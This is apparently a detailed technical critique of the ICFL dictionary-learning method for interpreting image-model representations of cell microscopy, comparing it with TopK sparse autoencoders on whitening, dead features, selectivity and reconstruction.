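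Ando and colleagues anticipated the objection about noise and tested it by deleting axes. When they deleted the lowest-variance axes first, accuracy could fall well below 90% while the remaining axes still held more than 75% of the total variance. When they deleted the highest-variance axes first, accuracy stayed above 90% with only 20–30% of the variance left. Batch effects were concentrated on the high-variance axes. In their data, the low-variance axes carried most of the useful signal. But their representations had only 192 numbers, and a vector of 1,664 has more room for axes that carry no useful signal.

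More recent evidence is less favourable to whitening. *MorphoHELM* (Hayir, Crawford and Lu, 2026) compared several image models on public Cell Painting data and found that whitening harmed performance in most cases. In its more detailed analysis, whitening could help in tasks that compare averages over many replicates, but it could hurt in matching individual wells, possibly because it removed biological signal entangled with batch differences. Hayir and colleagues whitened each batch separately and do not say that they used only controls, so they did not directly test the ICFL procedure. Still, ICFL trains on single crops, which are noisier than whole wells, so the result for individual wells seems relevant.

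The opposite risk is that whitening suppresses real effects. A perturbation can push cells along a direction in which healthy cells also vary, so Donhauser and colleagues go too far when they justify whitening by saying that the dominant directions among controls do not correspond to the perturbations of interest. The gene PLK-1, one of the paper's examples, helps cells divide. Knocking it out should move cells partly along the cell-cycle axis, which is the kind of axis that whitening shrinks.

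Strong effects can survive whitening. One feature the paper highlights responds to densely packed cells, even though density presumably varies among control wells too. Subtle effects are more at risk. In the earlier example, a second knockout might shift cells by $-2$ on the first axis and $+2$ on the second. In the raw data, this shift is perpendicular to the first knockout's. After whitening, the two shifts are $(0.2, 2)$ and $(-0.2, 2)$, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. ICFL resets one of any two columns with a similarity above 0.9, so it could not keep a column for each knockout. It could tell them apart only by using another feature for the first axis, where the difference is now small.

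### Whitening without controls

Language models have no obvious equivalent of a control well. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) instead fitted the whitening on the model's ordinary activations, the same kind of data they used to train the autoencoder. They tested it on two small language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The average results for TopK SAEs were as follows.

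| | Without whitening | With whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (accuracy of a probe using the top feature) | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Explained variance | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Removal of spurious correlations | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.141 | 0.152 |

The last two rows show scores for disentanglement, or how cleanly features separate concepts. One tests whether deleting certain features removes an unwanted association, such as that between gender and profession. The other tests whether deleting the features for one class leaves the other classes unaffected. Whitening did not change either score by a statistically significant amount in TopK SAEs. In SAEs that use a sparsity penalty instead of TopK, it raised the scores from 0.176 to 0.271 and from 0.021 to 0.098, but both remained below those of the TopK SAEs without whitening.

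As in the cell images, reconstruction got slightly worse while single features became more informative, but the mechanism is probably different. In ICFL, whitening changes the reconstruction error itself. Sarawatula and Klindt undo the whitening before they compute this error, so it is measured as it would be without whitening. The encoder and decoder could also absorb the whitening matrix into their weights, so a whitened TopK SAE can represent the same functions as an ordinary one, apart from any constraints on the length of the columns. The benefit therefore has to come from the solution that training reaches, and they argue that whitening makes this solution easier to find. The lower explained variance does not fit this argument well, because the whitened TopK SAE ended up with a worse value of the error it was trained to minimise.

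The effect of whitening also depends on which cells it is fitted on. Suppose half of the cells in the earlier example are controls and half have the knockout. Whitening fitted on all of them divides the second axis by 1.41 instead of 1, because the knockout adds to the spread there. This shrinks the shift from 2 to 1.41 and gives both axes a variance of 1. Whitening fitted on the controls alone leaves the second axis with a variance of 2, against 1.01 for the first. Directions in which perturbations add variation therefore keep a higher variance, which favors learning dictionary features for them first.

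## How ICFL compares with TopK sparse autoencoders

Donhauser and colleagues found that ICFL had far fewer dead features than a TopK SAE, where almost all features were dead. ICFL's single features also followed biological labels more closely, and its reconstructions matched the originals better. The TopK SAE's dead features probably explain much of these two differences. Reconstructions from the two methods kept about the same amount of biological information.

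### The tests

The team trained both methods on the same crops for the same number of steps, and each could use at most 100 of its 8,192 features at a time. The team then compared them on five labelling tasks. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe on the original MAE-G representations.

| Task | Labels | Samples | Random guessing | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell type | 23 | 110,971 | 4.3% | 97.2% |
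| Experimental batch | 272 | 80,000 | 0.4% | 87.8% |
| siRNA perturbation | 1,138 | 81,224 | 0.1% | 51.6% |
| CRISPR knockout | 5 | 79,555 | 20% | 94.6% |
| Group of related genes | 39 | 57,863 | 2.6% | 32.1% |

These are balanced accuracies, which average the probe's accuracy on each label so that common labels don't dominate. The five CRISPR knockouts are easy to classify because they are standard benchmarks with strong, consistent effects. The gene groups are much harder, and even with the full representation, the probe's balanced accuracy is only about one third.

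### Dead features

The counts of dead features differ enormously between the two methods.

| | Dead | Share of 8,192 | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICFL without whitening | 55 | 0.7% | 8,137 |
| ICFL with whitening | 341 | 4.2% | 7,851 |
| TopK SAE without whitening | 7,640 | 93.3% | 552 |
| TopK SAE with whitening | 8,026 | 98.0% | 166 |

Whitening increased the number of dead features in ICFL sixfold and reduced the TopK SAE's remaining live features by 70%.

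A TopK SAE that always selects 100 features needs at least 100 live ones, so 166 is close to the minimum. If 166 features fill 100 places for every crop, each is active on about 60% of crops on average, compared with at most 1.3% for ICFL. The whitened TopK SAE in this comparison is therefore hardly sparse, and a feature that is active on most images is unlikely to represent one specific concept.

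### Was the baseline well tuned?

The TopK SAE's rates of dead features look like those of an autoencoder trained without countermeasures. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. With two countermeasures, only 7% died in the paper's largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features. The first was an auxiliary loss that trains dead features on the error that the live ones leave. The second was to start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each feature initially detects the same direction it writes.

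It is unclear whether Donhauser and colleagues used the auxiliary loss or the transposed initialization for their TopK baseline. They describe the auxiliary loss in the same sentence that refers readers to their table of dead features, which could mean that the baseline included it. But the training loss they print for the TopK SAE has only the squared error, and they give no weight for an auxiliary term. They don't mention the transposed initialization for the baseline, and they link to no code that could be checked.

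The auxiliary loss might not have been enough to prevent feature death anyway. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained identical TopK SAEs on language, vision, protein and genomic models. Almost no features died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. In the worst cases, the auxiliary loss could not bring the share of dead features below 75%.

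They trace much of this to the average representation, $\mu$. When training starts, the score of a feature with encoder row $w_m$ splits into two parts:

$$w_m \cdot x = w_m \cdot \mu + w_m \cdot (x - \mu).$$

The first part is the same for every input, and only the second depends on what the input contains. If $\mu$ is large, the first part decides the ranking. The same few features then win a place in the top $k$ every time, and the rest are dead before training begins. The ratio that matters is $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation of each entry of the representation. For large $\gamma$, the share of $n$ features that lose the competition on every input is roughly

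$$\Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 for 100,000 test inputs. With 100 of 8,192 features active, as in the ICFL comparison, the formula gives about 80% dead features at $\gamma = 3$ and 97% at $\gamma = 10$. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of features that died this way. Subtracting the mean cut the initial share of dead features on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%.

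Not subtracting the mean could therefore account for the 7,640 features that were dead without whitening. Donhauser and colleagues say they subtract the average control representation before running ICFL's search, but not whether they did the same for the TopK SAE. The 8,026 features that were dead with whitening are harder to explain, because whitening always subtracts the control mean. Simon and colleagues found that whitening left no dead features at initialisation in any model they tested.

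Nobody seems to have tested why the two results differ, so this explanation is an inference. One likely reason is that the two teams fitted the whitening on different kinds of data. Simon and colleagues used the model's general activations, the kind of data their SAEs train on. Donhauser and colleagues used unperturbed HUVEC cells, whereas their models' images included perturbed cells and other cell types. If the training crops had the same mix, their mean might not be zero after whitening. Other cell types may also lie far out on axes along which HUVEC cells barely vary, and whitening stretches those axes. The whitened training data could then have a large mean again, or have most of its variance in a few directions, which Simon and colleagues identify as a second cause of dead features.

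The two papers also counted dead features at different times. Simon and colleagues reported no dead features before training, and they warn that a high learning rate can kill features later. Donhauser and colleagues counted at the end of training. They used the same learning rate for every experiment, which may not have suited the TopK SAE with whitening, since they reported that this combination was highly unstable when they varied the rate. The definitions of a dead feature are unlikely to matter much, because never activating on 100,000 inputs is close to the ICFL paper's cut-off of 1 in 100,000.

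If a shared offset is the cause, ICFL's search is partly protected because the first round can remove most of the offset. But subtracting the mean of the training crops might give a TopK SAE much of the same protection with almost no extra computation.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, reduced dead features from 87% to below 1% in SAEs with a million features. They started the features in the directions where the data vary most and used an optimiser that suits rarely active features. Their SAEs were trained on the outputs of attention layers, which have unusually few effective dimensions, so the same recipe may do less for the representations that Donhauser and colleagues used. Still, the comparison with ICFL would be more convincing if most of the TopK SAE's features were alive.

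### Selectivity

To test single features, Donhauser and colleagues ran the centre crop of every image through the model and recorded which features were active. For each feature $m$ and label $i$, they computed the average selectivity and a stricter score, the maximum selectivity:

$$s_{\text{avg}} = P(z_m \neq 0 \mid i) - P(z_m \neq 0 \mid \text{not } i),$$

$$s_{\text{max}} = P(z_m \neq 0 \mid i) - \max_{j \neq i} P(z_m \neq 0 \mid j).$$

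Maximum selectivity compares how often a feature is active for one label with its highest rate for any other label, instead of with its rate across all the others together. Suppose a feature is active on 30% of images of one knockout, 28% of images of a second, and 5% of images overall. Its average selectivity for the first knockout is about 0.25, but its maximum selectivity is only 0.02. The feature may well describe a real effect that both knockouts have on cells, so low maximum selectivity isn't necessarily a fault.

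The table below shows how many ICFL features have an average selectivity above each threshold for at least one label. The 0.1 column appears only in the February 2025 version of *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*.

| Task | Above 0.5 | Above 0.2 | Above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell type | 73 | 455 | 928 |
| Experimental batch | 11 | 77 | 243 |
| siRNA perturbation | 0 | 141 | 681 |
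| CRISPR knockout | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Group of related genes | 0 | 37 | 166 |

No feature comes close to being a detector for one gene. Even for cell types, which a linear probe separates almost perfectly, fewer than 1% of the features score above 0.5.

The 0.1 threshold is too low to mean much for the siRNAs. Each siRNA has only about 71 samples, so a feature active at random on 5% of images has a better than even chance of passing 0.1 for at least one of the 1,138 siRNAs. The gene groups have about 1,500 samples each, so chance is a much less plausible explanation for their 166 features.

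To compare ICFL with the TopK SAE, the team took the highest selectivity score that any feature achieved for each label. ICFL scored higher throughout. Its maximum selectivity was high for almost every cell type, but only a little over 0.1 for the harder labels.

This way of scoring favours whichever method has more live features, and with whitening ICFL has 47 times as many (7,851 against the TopK SAE's 166). Suppose every live feature, from either method, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being selective for a given label. ICFL would then almost certainly have at least one selective feature, while the TopK SAE would have only a 15% chance of having one, so ICFL would win easily without having better features. A fairer test would draw equal numbers of live features from each method, or compare the whole distribution of scores.

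TopK features also score lower because they are dense. A feature that is active on 60% of all images can be active at most 40 percentage points more often on images with a rare label, so its average selectivity for that label cannot exceed about 0.4. The limit is about 0.99 for a feature that is active on 1% of images.

A biologist who wants a feature for a particular cell type is still more likely to find one in the ICFL dictionary than in the TopK one. But the scores don't show that ICFL's search produces better features than a trained encoder would if none of its features were dead.

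Moving from MAE-L to the larger MAE-G consistently raised selectivity for ICFL and clearly lowered it for the TopK SAE. Donhauser and colleagues suggest that the TopK SAE has more trouble finding interpretable features in richer representations after whitening. A simpler possibility is that more of the SAE's features died on the larger model. They do not report dead features for each model, so it is impossible to tell.

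### Reconstruction and retained signal

ICFL also reconstructed representations more accurately than the TopK SAE. The cosine similarity between original and reconstruction was higher at every sparsity tested, with and without whitening. In the February 2025 version of the paper, the plotted values across both methods range from roughly 0.4 to 0.8 with whitening and from roughly 0.88 to 0.94 without it.

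Dead features probably also account for part of this gap. Apart from the fixed offset, a dictionary with 166 live columns can only produce vectors in a 166-dimensional space. Whitened control cells vary equally in all 1,664 dimensions of MAE-G, so even the best fit within that space would have a cosine similarity of only about $\sqrt{166/1664} \approx 0.32$ with a typical control crop. The similarity can be higher for perturbed cells, because their variation is less evenly spread. ICFL doesn't have this limit, because it chooses from thousands of columns for each crop.

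In the linear probes on the reconstructions, ICFL kept almost all of the signal for cell types, batches and the five strong knockouts. For the siRNAs and gene groups, which involve subtler changes, it kept a substantial part of the signal, but accuracy dropped significantly. Donhauser and colleagues acknowledge this loss and leave open whether the dictionary, the size of the image model or a non-linear encoding of subtle changes caused it.

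The TopK SAE did about as well as ICFL on these probes, which seems inconsistent with the paper's statement that ICFL with whitening retained more biological signal than TopK SAEs. The statement would make sense if it compared ICFL with whitening to a TopK SAE without whitening, since whitening clearly improved probe results for both methods. The advantage would then come from whitening rather than ICFL. Larger models also improved probe results on the two hard tasks for both methods, so the TopK SAE's drop in selectivity on MAE-G did not come with a drop in the information it kept.

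The TopK SAE matched ICFL with surprisingly few live features. Apparently, about 166 well-chosen dimensions hold most of the information that ICFL's reconstructions preserve for these tasks. If so, principal component analysis with 166 components might do nearly as well, and would have been a useful control. The probes can check what information a method loses, but they can't show whether its features are interpretable, because a good compression of the data could score as well as a dictionary of meaningful features.

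### Comparison with hand-designed features

CellProfiler is a widely used program that measures cells with features designed by experts. Donhauser and colleagues compared ICFL with 964 of these features on public images of about 25 of the siRNA perturbations. CellProfiler measures each cell separately, so they averaged each feature over all the cells in an image. They counted a feature as active if its value was unusually high or low, with cut-offs that left about 100 active features per image.

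The paper reports that ICFL almost matched the selectivity of CellProfiler's hand-designed features. That seems truer on average than for the most distinctive perturbations. Judging by the plot in the February version, CellProfiler's best scores for those reach about 0.7 and ICFL's only about 0.4. ICFL also had about eight times as many features to take the best score from. Still, coming close is a respectable result for features that nobody designed. CellProfiler did best with about 300 active features, which suggests that the limit of 100 held CellProfiler back somewhat.

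The best CellProfiler score and the best ICFL score were correlated at 0.71 across perturbations. Donhauser and colleagues take this as a sign that the two sets of features capture similar patterns. It could equally mean that some perturbations change cells so strongly that any reasonable set of features would capture the change. Correlating the features themselves across images would be a more direct test. The comparison also leaves out the TopK SAE, so it doesn't help in choosing between the two dictionary methods.

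### Picking out single cells

Although the dictionary is trained on averages over whole crops, one can compare a feature direction with each of a crop's 1,024 patches. The cosine similarities form a heatmap showing where in the image the feature is strongest. Donhauser and colleagues tested this on one feature that correlates with knockouts of genes for adherens junctions, the structures that hold neighbouring cells together. Cells without these junctions become small, round and isolated. CRISPR fails to edit some cells, which stay flat and spread out like untreated ones.

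An expert labelled 124 cells in five of the eight images most strongly aligned with the feature, judging 93 perturbed and 31 control-like. The heatmap was bright over all 93 perturbed cells and dark over 27 of the 31 control-like ones (87%). With so few control-like cells, the 95% confidence interval for that 87% runs from about 71% to 95%, even if the cells are treated as independent. To avoid relying on anyone's judgement of dark and bright, the team also outlined the cells and compared the heatmap values inside them, which differed clearly between perturbed and control-like cells.

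The same analysis found no significant difference between perturbed cells and empty background. The feature may therefore respond to the absence of spread-out cells rather than to anything specific to the perturbed cells. Donhauser and colleagues lean towards a similar interpretation. They describe bright rings around the shrunken cells, where the actin skeleton would normally extend, and note that exposed background is characteristic of this knockout. Heatmaps for knockouts of two other genes, PLK-1 and TMED-2, were also brightest where there were no cells.

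A feature that detects missing cell material can still help sort cells, but a simple map of actin-channel brightness might sort them just as well. The team did not report that comparison. They also did not report a heatmap from a TopK feature or from the average difference between knockout and control images.
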